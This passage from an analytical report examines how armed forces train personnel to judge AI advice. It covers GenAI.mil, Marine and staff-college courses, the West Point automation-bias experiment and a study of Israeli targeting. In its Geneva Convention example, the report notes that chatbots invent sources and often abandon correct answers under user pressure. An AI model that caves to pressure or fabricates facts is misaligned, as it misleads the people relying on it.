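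The laws of war come closer to requiring a check. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States never ratified the protocol, though most of its allies did. Because the duty is to verify, an investigator can ask which sources a staff consulted before a strike. The protocol does not specify how many sources are enough, or whether a second program using the same imagery counts as another source. The Tornado crew's IFF check raises the same question.

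The Pentagon has a more specific rule for AI-generated code. An instruction on software development that took effect in September 2026 treats this code as unverified. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, someone must review the code for security flaws, logical errors and subtle bugs before adding it to a program, and a human must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Teams must also record which models and versions they used.

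An inspector can establish whether such a review took place. A similar rule for targeting might treat each recommended target as unverified until a named analyst had compared it with a source the system did not use and logged the result. The rule would still not set a pass mark, since a tired reviewer can approve bad code or a bad target after a glance. It would also be harder to follow in combat, where a second source may not exist and a delay may lead to deaths.

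None of these policies sets a pass mark for how well trainees handle wrong advice from an AI. Individual schools and units may set one in unpublished training standards.

### Is a trained human a real safeguard?

Witnesses addressed this question at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, had announced the hearing in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) as an examination of military AI's implications for human rights. Military Times reported the testimony in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

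The commission opened with a case in which a human prevented a disaster. In Kirkuk in 2004, an Army squad leader, Nick Ellison, came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A system trained to detect gunfire would presumably have marked the car as hostile. Ellison was in the street and could see the man's face, but an officer reading a list of coordinates doesn't have that information.

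There is also some evidence that military education helps. Kahn and colleagues found that West Point cadets used AI advice on a target-identification task better than members of the public did, but the researchers caution that they cannot prove training was the reason.

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She argued that the person who presses it often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge the recommendation, especially when supervising several systems at once. She cited Ukraine, where AI has cut the time some decisions take from hours to minutes.

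Her objection is more about working conditions than skill, and training can only partly address it. In an invented example, an analyst receives 300 recommended targets in a ten-hour shift, 15 of them wrong, and needs 15 minutes to check each one against an independent source. The analyst has time to check 40. If those are chosen at random, the analyst would catch about two of the errors. If training made the analyst three times better than chance at choosing which to check, the analyst would catch about six, and nine wrong targets would still go through. Checking all 300 in one shift would take eight analysts.

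Armies adopt these systems partly so that they don't need extra analysts. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people using Maven in an American corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 support staff during the Iraq war. A much smaller staff has fewer people who might notice a wrong target, although most of those 2,000 were probably not checking one another's targets.

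Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, called for AI education across the military and specialised courses for people who work with targeting and intelligence systems. He explained that a small change in input can make statistical AI produce a very different answer, so experience with ordinary software is a poor guide to when AI will fail. He also warned that investigators may be unable to reconstruct why a complex system made a particular recommendation. An instructor reviewing a mistake with a class would face the same difficulty.

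Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace cautioned against blaming AI for every potential problem. He noted that AI can help staffs verify intelligence, and that before any software runs, commanders decide how much civilian harm they will accept. Skill in judging AI output would not correct a bad limit on that harm.

Outsiders can learn little about the role of AI in a strike, as the deadliest incident raised at the hearing shows. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab, killing at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had been inside its perimeter until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. American investigators have said that US forces probably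 carried out the strike, but the Pentagon has not released their findings. More than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had helped select the target, but there is no public answer.

Current satellite images would have shown the wall, with or without AI, and the school had its own website. Instructors can teach personnel to compare an old target file with recent evidence, and can test them on it. It is unknown whether anyone in this case had the time or the duty to make that comparison.

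Feldstein wanted the Pentagon to review its strikes afterwards and record whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets correctly. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved. The department's capacity for this work has been shrinking. In May its inspector general found that the programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff, its data platform was no longer funded and its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Without records of AI errors in past strikes, instructors have to guess which errors their students are most likely to meet.

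## What armed forces teach: GenAI.mil instruction and staff college courses

The US Department of Defense has given language models to far more people than it has given targeting software. By September 2026, about 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial language models (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Just over 100,000 use the Maven Smart System, the department's targeting software.

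GenAI.mil gives staff access to language models, which write text by predicting what is likely to come next. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, mainly for office work. On 31 August 2026 it announced that it was adding ChatGPT and Grok, as Fortune (2026) reported. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said in September that the most advanced models would also go onto the secret and top-secret networks. Habits that staff form while drafting memos could then affect how they handle intelligence.

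### GenAI.mil: access first, training later

About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before GenAI.mil launched. The platform passed one million users within two months, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, and DefenseScoop (2026) reported 1.5 million in June. Mazol estimated that half a million people now use it almost every day.

The latest figures conflict. In the same week that Mazol spoke of 1.7 million users, the Pentagon's top AI officer claimed more than two million in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Weekly users can't exceed total users, so one official probably had old data or was counting something other than people.

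The GenAI.mil launch announcement promised employees "no-cost training", according to *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, an article from the special operations association SOAA. But some users and experts saw little sign of rigorous training before the release, DefenseScoop reported. In February the Pentagon announced that it would add ChatGPT to the platform and that training for all personnel would continue. The announcement did not address the risk of factual errors, according to a news report on the website of JTNC, a Pentagon office for tactical networks.

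The department does not appear to require a course before people log in to GenAI.mil. The Marine Corps made GenAI.mil its standard platform in January, in a message titled *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance*. DefenseScoop reported that the message made all personnel responsible for "critically evaluating and verifying any output" before official use. Semper Admin Portal's guide to the message, *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, lists ten things a Marine will learn from it. One is the user's responsibility for the output, and most of the others concern permitted data, login and older systems.

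The Corps did not order a course until May, and gave Marines until 31 December to finish it. The practical exercises link to GenAI.mil, so Marines must be able to use the platform before they complete the course. For much of 2026, a Marine could therefore be responsible for verifying AI output without having been taught how.

The U.S. Coast Guard, part of the Department of Homeland Security, asks for a little more. It told users that they must read the rules of behaviour for generative AI in full and complete a further mandatory step before starting. Reading the rules makes people accountable but gives them no practice in spotting false statements.

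### Forty-five minutes for every Marine

The Marine course takes about 45 minutes online, and every active-duty and reserve Marine must take it once. New Marines have 12 months after entry-level training to complete it. The order, U.S. Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course*, allows students using a personal device to do the exercises with a commercial language model instead. According to Marine Corps Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year's end* (2026), the course is meant to familiarise Marines with generative AI.

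DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the course covers how AI can support decisions and that the Corps described its emphasis as "awareness rather than technical expertise". A spokesman told Task & Purpose that the course was a foundational step. Intermediate and advanced courses are expected to follow in the next fiscal year.

The Corps records only completion in its personnel database, so a Marine who learned to check every citation will have the same entry as one who learned nothing. A short lesson may still be worth giving to so many people, particularly those who have never heard that a language model can invent a source. But 45 minutes, most of it presumably on what AI can do, is unlikely to teach anyone to tell a good answer from a bad one in their own job.

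Major Christopher Clark, the Marine Corps' AI lead, also sees training as a way to increase adoption. At an event in July, he called it "really the key" because some Marines are very hesitant and need to feel comfortable with the technology, MeriTalk reported. Hesitation can be a form of under-reliance, so he may be addressing a real problem. But comfort may lead people to accept more advice without judging it much better, as the fuller display did in the used-car experiment.

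The Pentagon has also mandated use of the platform and set up a GenAI.mil Task Force to speed up adoption (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*). The task force sends experts to work with units, builds tools there and relies on trained "champions" to spread them. The task force's leader, Captain Ryan Hetrick, said that one tool built with the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, and that another cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds (MeriTalk, *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*). He gave no error rates, and the 85 hours saved on the cyber task may have included time spent checking as well as drudgery.

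Army recruiters can ask a chatbot which waiver an applicant needs instead of asking a senior recruiter. The Army says this fills gaps that training cannot cover. It also means that senior recruiters, who might have noticed a wrong answer, no longer hear the question.

In November a senior official described plans to make AI a "fundamental requirement" in training cybersecurity staff, according to *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026).

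The office best placed to set a common standard for this teaching is short of staff. The Government Accountability Office found that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because officials were busy writing guidance on generative AI. Six of the ten defence organisations in the survey said sharing resources and good practice would help them. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the staff shortage could make it harder to build AI literacy across the force.

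### The staff college elective

The US Army Command and General Staff College teaches more of the Army's field-grade officers, mostly majors, than any other school. Its AI Basics elective takes 48 hours, compared with 45 minutes for the Marine course. The first run had 130 students, including chaplains, medical officers, military police, and officers from other services and allied countries. Nearly two-thirds of the students had little or no experience using AI in an operational setting, according to *Beyond the basic rifleman*, an EIN Presswire news release about the course.

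Lieutenant Colonels Timothy Williams and Anthony Joyce designed the course after seeing how unevenly their students used AI. They first teach how a language model works, including how it is trained, takes in data and divides text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Students then use this knowledge to build agents, AI tools set up to do a particular job with some independence.

Knowing about tokens could help officers rely on AI appropriately by showing them that fluent writing is not evidence of accuracy. A model that predicts likely text can produce a plausible but false regulation number as easily as a real one. Someone still has to look up the number to find out whether it is real.

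Williams wants officers to know AI as well as soldiers know their rifles, including how it works and what to do when it malfunctions. The comparison works for the mechanism, but a soldier notices a jammed rifle at once because it stops firing. A language model that has made a mistake keeps producing the same confident prose, so the officer needs a way to find the mistake before fixing it.

The students built AI agents as their final products. Lieutenant Colonel Victor Simukonda of the Zambia Army built one called Vanguard to help soldiers understand doctrine and military information. Major Andrew Fletcher, a civil affairs officer with very little previous experience with AI, built one to help analyse reports from small detachments in the field. He planned to take it to his next command, in the 96th Civil Affairs Battalion.

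Building an agent may improve a person's judgement of AI, since a builder who tests it sees it fail. It may also worsen that judgement, if people are more forgiving of a tool they made themselves. Fletcher's soldiers will also get advice from his agent, but they did not see its mistakes during the course, and the release gives no error rate for it or any other agent.

The release quotes both instructors and two students, all enthusiastic. Fletcher said the course "completely changes your mental framework", and Joyce said that all the students had become "Soldier Developers". This is evidence that participants were satisfied and that students finished products. The release reports no grades and no test in which students had to accept or reject advice that the instructors knew to be right or wrong.

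A test of that kind would fit easily into 48 hours. Joyce expects the number of students who leave with these skills to nearly triple next year, and some of the opening lessons will move into the core course that everyone takes. With several hundred students, the college could randomly choose half to take the elective a term before the others and test both groups in between, so nobody would have to miss the course.

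### An AI that grades papers

Joyce and his colleagues have tested Athena, one of their own agents, which helps faculty grade essays. He describes it in *AI-First Professional Military Education* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) and argues that grading resembles targeting, because in both a person applies set criteria to a case, receives a recommendation from an AI and keeps the final decision. He asks how the Army can expect AI to improve targeting decisions if it cannot show that AI improves grading.

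In a blind test, Athena graded 50 exams that faculty had already graded. Its grade was within five percentage points of the faculty grade on 84% of them, and the average gap was 2.6 points. Joyce calls this a powerful validation, but he does not report how much the faculty grades varied. If most were within two or three points of the class average, a program that gave every exam the average would have done about as well.

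The test also measured the wrong thing for training purposes, because it compared Athena's grades with the faculty's without examining how the faculty used its advice. The most relevant cases are the eight exams on which the two differed by more than five points. An instructor who sees Athena's grade might correct a careless mark or abandon a sound one. Joyce gives no count of either. To count them, the college would need several experienced graders to agree beforehand on a fair grade for each exam.

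Joyce sees training people as the main purpose. He wants faculty to go through "hundreds of repetitions" of questioning Athena's recommendations before anyone asks a commander to question a targeting system. To help them, Athena simulates 50 graders of five types, including strict, lenient and doctrinaire ones, and shows where they disagree. A later version used models from two companies, for a total of 100 graders. Joyce's lesson for a commander is to look at the dissenting minority and ask what is causing the dissent.

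That habit is useful because differing opinions can alert people to an uncertain case. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because fifty simulated graders running on one model can all share its mistake. Similarly, in 2003 two Patriot batteries and a command centre all believed the same false missile was real. Using a second company's model reduces the problem but does not remove it, since both models may have been trained on much of the same text.

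### Other schools and the Air Force

The Naval Postgraduate School was working on AI literacy before GenAI.mil existed. *Not-So-Artificial Intelligence* (Woida, Leavitt and colleagues, 2024), a set of slides from the school's writing centre, lists 17 competencies from an academic framework, including knowing which problems suit AI. The slides warn that people without such knowledge may overestimate or underestimate a system's abilities, so the warning covers both over-reliance and under-reliance.

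The centre also had nine years' experience with a narrower tool, software that flags possible plagiarism. A coach reviews the software's report with the student before the thesis is final, so a person interprets each flag. One slide described the result as "it works (probably)". The school counted possible citation problems in draft theses, tested students' writing and surveyed their opinions. It did not report how often students or coaches accepted a mistaken flag.

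Air University, the Air Force's centre for professional education, has published more proposals than courses. *Educating the AI-Ready Warfighter* (Smith, 2025), an essay by an officer at the Air War College, criticises blanket bans such as "AI use is forbidden in the production of this paper" as unenforceable, and cites the college's own syllabuses. It proposes that students disclose their use of AI, compare its answers with their own and look for bias in AI-generated scenarios. Comparing answers is a promising exercise if students write theirs first, because an instructor can then see when the AI changed a student's mind and whether it should have.

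In August 2026 RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the government, published a report on AI skills in the Air Force. According to *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (Stassis, 2026), RAND argues that the service should treat AI as a readiness issue in all critical career fields, not only for technical specialists. RAND recommends "just-in-time" training, given close to when people need the skill, and "stackable" certificates, short qualifications that add up over a career.

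Just-in-time training is appealing for teaching appropriate reliance because people who take a course shortly before using a system have less time to forget it. The Air Force could award a certificate for attendance or for passing a test that includes wrong AI advice, and an officer's record would look the same unless the certificate stated what it was for.

| Programme | Form | What the published results measure |
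|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil launch | Apparently no required course before access | Number of users and agents |
| GenAI.mil Task Force | Experts work inside units and train champions | Hours saved |
| Marine Corps basic course | 45 minutes online, once | Completion |
| Staff college elective | 48 hours, with an agent to build | Attendance, agents built, students' opinions |
| Staff college grading agent | Faculty grade with AI advice | Agreement between AI and faculty grades |
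| Naval Postgraduate School writing centre | Coaching and classes | Writing skill, citation problems, students' opinions |

None of these programmes has published a measurement of calibrated reliance. Researchers have measured it in West Point cadets, but in a separate experiment, not a course evaluation. Some military exercises include deliberate errors in AI output.

### Should officers learn the work first?

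Instructors disagree about how much an officer should be able to do without AI before relying on it. James Lacey of Marine Corps University argued in April 2025 that military schools should embrace AI fully. His students had used it to write papers and presentations and, in one case, to predict the questions he would ask in their oral exams. Joyce's elective is based on a similar belief that officers learn most by building and using AI tools.

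Matthew Woessner, a dean at the National Defense University, replied to Lacey in *A Guide to Collaborating With AI in the Military Classroom* (Woessner, 2025). He accepted that banning AI would be futile but thought that he and Lacey could use it well only because they had decades of knowledge to check it against. Students who skip the reading never acquire that knowledge. He wants regular checkpoints at which students work without AI, through oral exams, handwritten essays and class discussion, much as children learn arithmetic before they get a calculator. He also wants faculty to discuss AI's flaws whenever a class uses it, and to praise students who find one.

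In *AI in Military Education*, Augier and Porchia describe this worry more precisely, using three terms from a medical paper. Never-skilling is failing to learn something because AI always did it, mis-skilling is learning a mistake from AI, and de-skilling is losing an ability one used to have. They still favour using AI in class, in ways that keep students thinking. In *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, published by West Point's Modern War Institute, Reid (2026) asks commanders to sort tasks into those machines should do, those people and machines should share, and those soldiers must be able to do alone, and then to train and assess soldiers accordingly.

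Being able to do a task without AI probably helps an officer judge when to rely on it, because rejecting a wrong recommendation usually requires some other idea of the right answer. An officer who cannot estimate the fuel needed for an advance, for example, has only a general feeling of doubt to set against an AI's estimate.

But Woessner's observations suggest that knowing the work is not enough. At the Army War College, he saw students readily challenge their classmates but defer to AI on controversial questions. Most of these students are lieutenant colonels and colonels who learned their profession long before chatbots appeared. He gives no numbers, and because the questions were matters of opinion, it is hard to say whether deferring was a mistake. Still, an officer could pass every AI-free exam and then accept AI output without questioning it.

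Scepticism can also go wrong, as one of Woessner's examples may show. He asked ChatGPT whether a country must obey the Geneva Convention even if its enemy completely ignores it. ChatGPT said yes, which Woessner thought contradicted the text, and he kept arguing until it conceded that gross violations affect the other side's obligations. He presents this as an expert catching an error. But ChatGPT's first answer is close to the usual reading among international lawyers, because the parties to the 1949 conventions promised to respect them "in all circumstances". Woessner may have talked ChatGPT out of a mostly correct answer. Chatbots often give way under pressure, so students who learn to push until the AI backs down are learning an unreliable way to check whether it was wrong.

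Woessner hopes students will come to treat AI sceptically by reflex. Such a reflex would make them follow both right and wrong advice less often, as the invented course A did. He also wants them to ask whether the AI left out an important fact, and whether another system describes the dispute differently and why. These questions are better because they at least point to evidence that could separate a good answer from a bad one.

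Learning by heavy use has a different weakness. Practice improves judgement when people find out that they were wrong, but in office work they seldom do. A major who sends up a summary containing an invented figure may never learn of the error. The department could test whether heavy use alone teaches calibrated reliance by comparing some of the half a million people who already use GenAI.mil almost daily with occasional users. The comparison would be rough, since keen users differ from reluctant ones in other ways.

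Joyce proposes grading the student's conversation with the AI as well as the finished paper, as a mathematics teacher grades the working. The conversation would show whether the student questioned a claim or asked for a source, but not any checking done in a library or by telephone.

A college could usefully combine the two sides' methods by giving students one staff problem without AI and a similar one with an AI that is sometimes wrong, then checking whether those who do best alone also catch the most errors. To find out which kind of teaching helps more, it would have to randomly assign students to start with either AI-free practice or heavy AI use. Such a study will get harder to run. Joyce says the captains now reaching the college have more experience with AI than earlier classes had, and in a few years hardly any students may have learned staff work without it.

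## The aircraft-identification experiment with West Point cadets

In 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took the kind of test that the new AI courses lack. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin asked them to identify aircraft in pictures, gave them advice that was sometimes wrong, and counted how often they changed their answers. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as 702 young people who had taken part in a nine-country survey in 2022. The researchers and the press took this as a sign that military education works, but the experiment only compared the two groups and did not train anyone.

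### The task and its nine conditions

Participants had to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using a guide to three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had seven or ten seconds to answer in each of ten test rounds. In the last five, one of the three features was completely hidden, so they could not check the answer by eye.

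After giving a first answer, the participant usually received a recommendation from a supposed team member, and could then keep the answer or change it. The recommendation came in eight versions:

- The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
- The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still being tested and trained.
- The advice was either right or wrong.

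In the ninth condition, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood. Each round's condition was drawn at random.

The advice was wrong in half of the advice conditions, so overall it was no better than chance, and the thoroughly tested adviser was wrong as often as the untested one. Participants had no way of knowing this. The design allows a fair comparison of two groups, but it does not show how either would perform with a system that is right 90% of the time.

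The experiment also could not measure omission errors, because participants who got no advice had no chance to revise.

### Can a little knowledge make over-reliance worse?

The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an earlier study that gave the same task to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. They thought people who know nothing about AI might ignore its advice, those who know a little might defer to it, and those who know a lot might judge when to follow it.

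The researchers scored each person's AI background from 0 to 1, based on a short quiz, how much the person had heard about AI, and experience with programming and AI products. They estimated that people with the lowest score had a 20% chance of switching answers after receiving advice from an AI. The chance rose to 25% for people with middle scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. For familiarity alone, it rose from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%.

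If this curve describes what happens as a person learns, a short introductory course could do harm by moving complete beginners from ignoring AI to deferring to it, without teaching them enough to get past that stage. The 45-minute Marine Corps course is short enough that it might have this effect.

The evidence for that is weaker than the curve suggests. Horowitz and Kahn did not teach anyone about AI, so people with middling scores may have differed from beginners in other ways. Switching is also not the same as over-reliance, because some people switched from a wrong answer to a right one. Knowledge seemed to help people switch correctly. Among those who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that went from wrong to right, rather than right to wrong, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

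The top of the curve is also thinly supported. In the researchers' regression, the part of the equation that depends on AI background, B, is

1.289 × B − 1.547 × B²

This is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of switching. It peaks where B is about 0.42 and gives the 16% figure only where B equals 1, a score that nobody had. At the highest score in the sample, 0.86, the equation gives a probability of about 19 or 20%, almost exactly the beginners' rate. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly. The study therefore supports a modest rise in deference among people with some knowledge of AI, and a return to roughly the beginners' rate among the highest scorers.

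### What the cadets did

For the comparison with the West Point cadets, the researchers kept only the survey respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trials in the main count | 516 | 1,592 |
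| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Average AI background (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Average stated trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The two pairs of over-reliance figures differ mainly because they have different denominators. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all counted trials, including those in which the AI was right. The 8.3% and 18.2% come from a regression that is limited to trials with wrong advice, about half the total, and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. The second pair is closer to the rate at which cadets followed wrong advice, so it is the better one to quote.

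The cadets did better than the public, and chance is an unlikely explanation. They made 20 errors, compared with the roughly 46 they would have made at the public's rate. With so few errors, the size of the advantage is uncertain. The regression's margin of error runs from about 20% to about 80% lower odds of an error. Each cadet also saw wrong AI advice in an easy round only about once on average, so the results can't show whether an individual cadet was well calibrated or lucky.

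When the advice was correct, the researchers concluded, cadets were just as averse to the algorithm as the public was. They inferred that reducing over-reliance does not automatically reduce under-reliance, and that the two may need different remedies. The counts are poor evidence for this inference, though it may be true.

According to the paper, the count covers only easy rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. That should leave roughly 260 trials for the cadets and 780 for the public. The reported totals are twice as large and close to the number of easy rounds with any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 is 524, and 702 × 5 × 4/9 is 1,560). The count most likely includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. Someone who correctly identified an aircraft, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as rejecting correct advice.

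The cadets' figures also suggest that most of their supposed rejections of correct AI advice were agreements. The AI would have been right in about 258 of their 516 trials, and they kept their first answer in 229 of these, or 89%. The cadets could identify three aircraft in four without help, so in most of these trials they would have had nothing to change. If their first answers were as accurate as in practice, about 200 of the 229 supposed rejections were agreements. The same calculation for the public leaves some 300 real rejections, so the cadets may have been considerably more willing than the public to accept a correction. This estimate is fragile because it depends on how accurate people's first answers were in the easy rounds. Even so, the similar rates of 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public do not show that the two groups under-relied on AI equally.

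The same problem probably makes the cadets' advantage on wrong advice look smaller than it was. Only people whose first answer was right could switch to a wrong one, and cadets were right more often at first, so they had more chances to be misled.

### What they responded to

Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference (6.5% against 6.1%). The young members of the public barely responded to either the testing or the type of adviser. Overall switching rates are higher in the paper's summary tables (14% for cadets and 23% for the public), presumably because they are counted differently, but cadets switched less by both measures.

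The researchers connect this with West Point's aim of "justified confidence", in which a person's expectations of a system match its real accuracy. Asking how thorough a system's testing was is a good habit, and officers will often have little else to go on. In this experiment, though, the description of the adviser's testing was unrelated to its accuracy. Cadets who deferred to the adviser described as well tested were trusting a claim that a manufacturer could make in a brochure. The result shows that they took the claim into account, but not that they could judge whether it was true.

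In the regression, a person's attitude to AI did not predict whether that person followed wrong advice. Cadets and the public had nearly the same average trust score, with the cadets' slightly higher, but they differed more on individual questions. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while among the public, agreement exceeded disagreement by 26.6 points. Cadets were also more excited about AI and more worried about its dangers.

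### Did training make the difference?

Defense One covered the study optimistically under the headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). The article says that West Point's 2024–25 academic theme of humans and machines, along with other efforts, "seemed to work". Horowitz was more careful, telling Defense One that the study "suggests" training to reduce automation bias "could be effective", and that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military today.

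The researchers write in the body of the paper that the cause of the difference is beyond its scope, but in the conclusion they write that the results suggest education and training can mitigate biases in the use of AI advice.

The cadets were not randomly assigned to AI training, and they were not tested before it. They also differed from the public sample in many other ways. The academy selects its students, and 59% of the cadets had a background in science or engineering, compared with 36% of the public sample. The cadets were American, while the public sample came from nine countries, and the regression does not adjust for nationality. Cadets asked to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones may also have tried harder than people answering a polling company's questionnaire.

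Skill at the task is probably the most serious rival explanation. The public scored 52% in practice, hardly better than guessing between two possible answers, even with no time limit. People who are guessing have little reason to keep their answer when an adviser disagrees, whereas a cadet who can see that the tail is the wrong shape can reject the advice without knowing anything about AI. In the full survey of 9,000, people who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

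The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. This counts against the skill explanation, but not decisively. Five practice rounds measure ability only roughly, so adjusting for them removes only part of any difference in ability.

The regression also gives little support to the idea that the cadets did better because of their AI education. If that were the reason, one would expect people with more AI background to have done better too, but AI background had almost no relation to following wrong advice once the model took account of who was a cadet. The explanation could still be right, because the background score is crude and the regression tested only for a straight-line relationship, which could miss a curve that rises and then falls.

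The researchers argue that cadets had already moved past the stage at which a little knowledge of AI breeds overconfidence. The simple averages from the 2022 survey fit this explanation, since deference peaked at a knowledge score of about 0.2, well below the cadets' 0.41. But the regression curve peaks at about 0.42, which would put the average cadet near the peak. The two scores are not exactly comparable, because the later study weighted the parts differently and counted a technical degree. Still, the cadets were much less deferential than the public, so either the curve does not describe them or something other than knowledge of AI affected their deference.

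The three-year gap between the surveys also matters, because the public answered before ChatGPT's release and the cadets answered after it had become commonplace. The researchers think the comparison is still fair, because identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology and the average person still knows little about AI. They also acknowledge that some of the cadets' higher AI scores must come from the spread of these tools since 2022. Three years of ordinary chatbot use, including catching chatbots' mistakes, could have made young people in general more sceptical. A new public sample would show whether it did, and would be fairly inexpensive.

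West Point could learn more by testing each class when it arrives and again before it graduates. If newcomers already rejected wrong advice as often as the 2025 cadets, selection would be the better explanation. If they rejected it less often, something during the four years at the academy had helped, although the cause might be learning to identify aircraft or growing older. Isolating the effect of the AI teaching would still require giving it to some randomly chosen cadets earlier than others.

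Defense One also misread some details. It wrote that cadets were more likely to look at an AI tool's own confidence indicators, but participants saw only a sentence about testing. It reported that 87.7% of cadets saw beneficial uses for AI, but in the paper that figure is net agreement, the share who agree minus the share who disagree.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Identifying an aircraft from its wing tips is very different from approving a strike. *Black Box Warfare*, which the Journal of Conflict Resolution published online in July 2026, studied a task closer to a real strike decision. Its researchers built a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found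 strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding "explainable AI" features, which show part of the basis for a recommendation, reduced the aversion.

According to a commenter on the blog, both experiments compared recommendations from an AI with those from human analysts, and the second displayed three pieces of source data with each strike. The commenter also said that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. A lesson on how AI works would not change any of those influences.

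Preferring human analysts to the AI is under-reliance only if the AI's recommendations are at least as sound as theirs. Aircraft identification has a right answer, but whether a target justifies the expected civilian deaths is partly a moral and legal judgement. Someone who wants more than an algorithm's recommendation before approving a strike on a crowded building may be weighing the stakes properly.

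The finding is also hard to reconcile with accounts of the war in Gaza. Another commenter on Schneier on Security quoted the paper's passage on Lavender, an Israeli targeting system that identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign. According to reports the paper cites, many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The commenter wondered whether participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching.

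Workload is another possible explanation. A study participant with a few scenarios to consider has time to hesitate, unlike an operator with hundreds of targets waiting. Responsibility may also matter, since mistakes in an experiment harm no one. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre describes the worry that personnel will take less care if they can blame a machine when something goes wrong.

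Strikes can also increase greatly even when commanders are averse to individual AI recommendations. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) separates how these systems affect people's responses from how they affect the scale and speed of targeting. Suppose, hypothetically, that analysts propose ten targets a day and commanders approve eight. If an AI proposes 100 and warier commanders approve only half, they still approve 50, and more strikes go ahead without anyone examining them closely.

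The Israeli result is a reason not to assume that soldiers trust AI too much. If a unit already discounts good recommendations, a course made up mainly of stories about AI failures would lead it to discount them even more. The West Point figures also suggest caution. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in only about 8% of the trials where they received it, so a course on over-reliance could have raised accuracy on those trials by at most about eight percentage points. It might have lowered accuracy by more than that on other trials, as the hypothetical course A did.

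Concluding that training should build trust would be equally risky. The explanations in *Black Box Warfare* made personnel less averse to the AI, and the researchers say that people evaluated its recommendations more thoughtfully. But people who accept more of an AI's recommendations may also accept more of its errors, as they did in the used-car experiment. An army could test this by having its own operators use a similar replica and recording separately how often they accept sound and faulty recommendations. It would need to run the test twice, once with time to think and once with a queue of targets as long as the one they would face in war, because the same operators might trust the AI too much in one condition and too little in the other.

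## Cockpit and control-room experiments that exposed trainees to failures

Since the 1990s, psychologists have run experiments in simulated cockpits and control rooms that, unlike the West Point experiment, trained the participants. The aids were far simpler than modern AI. The experimenters scripted every alarm and recommendation, so they knew when the aid was wrong and could count how often people followed it anyway. Telling people that the aid could fail usually had little effect. Letting them watch it fail helped more, though mainly with the kind of failure they had already seen.

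### A simulated flight with an imperfect aid

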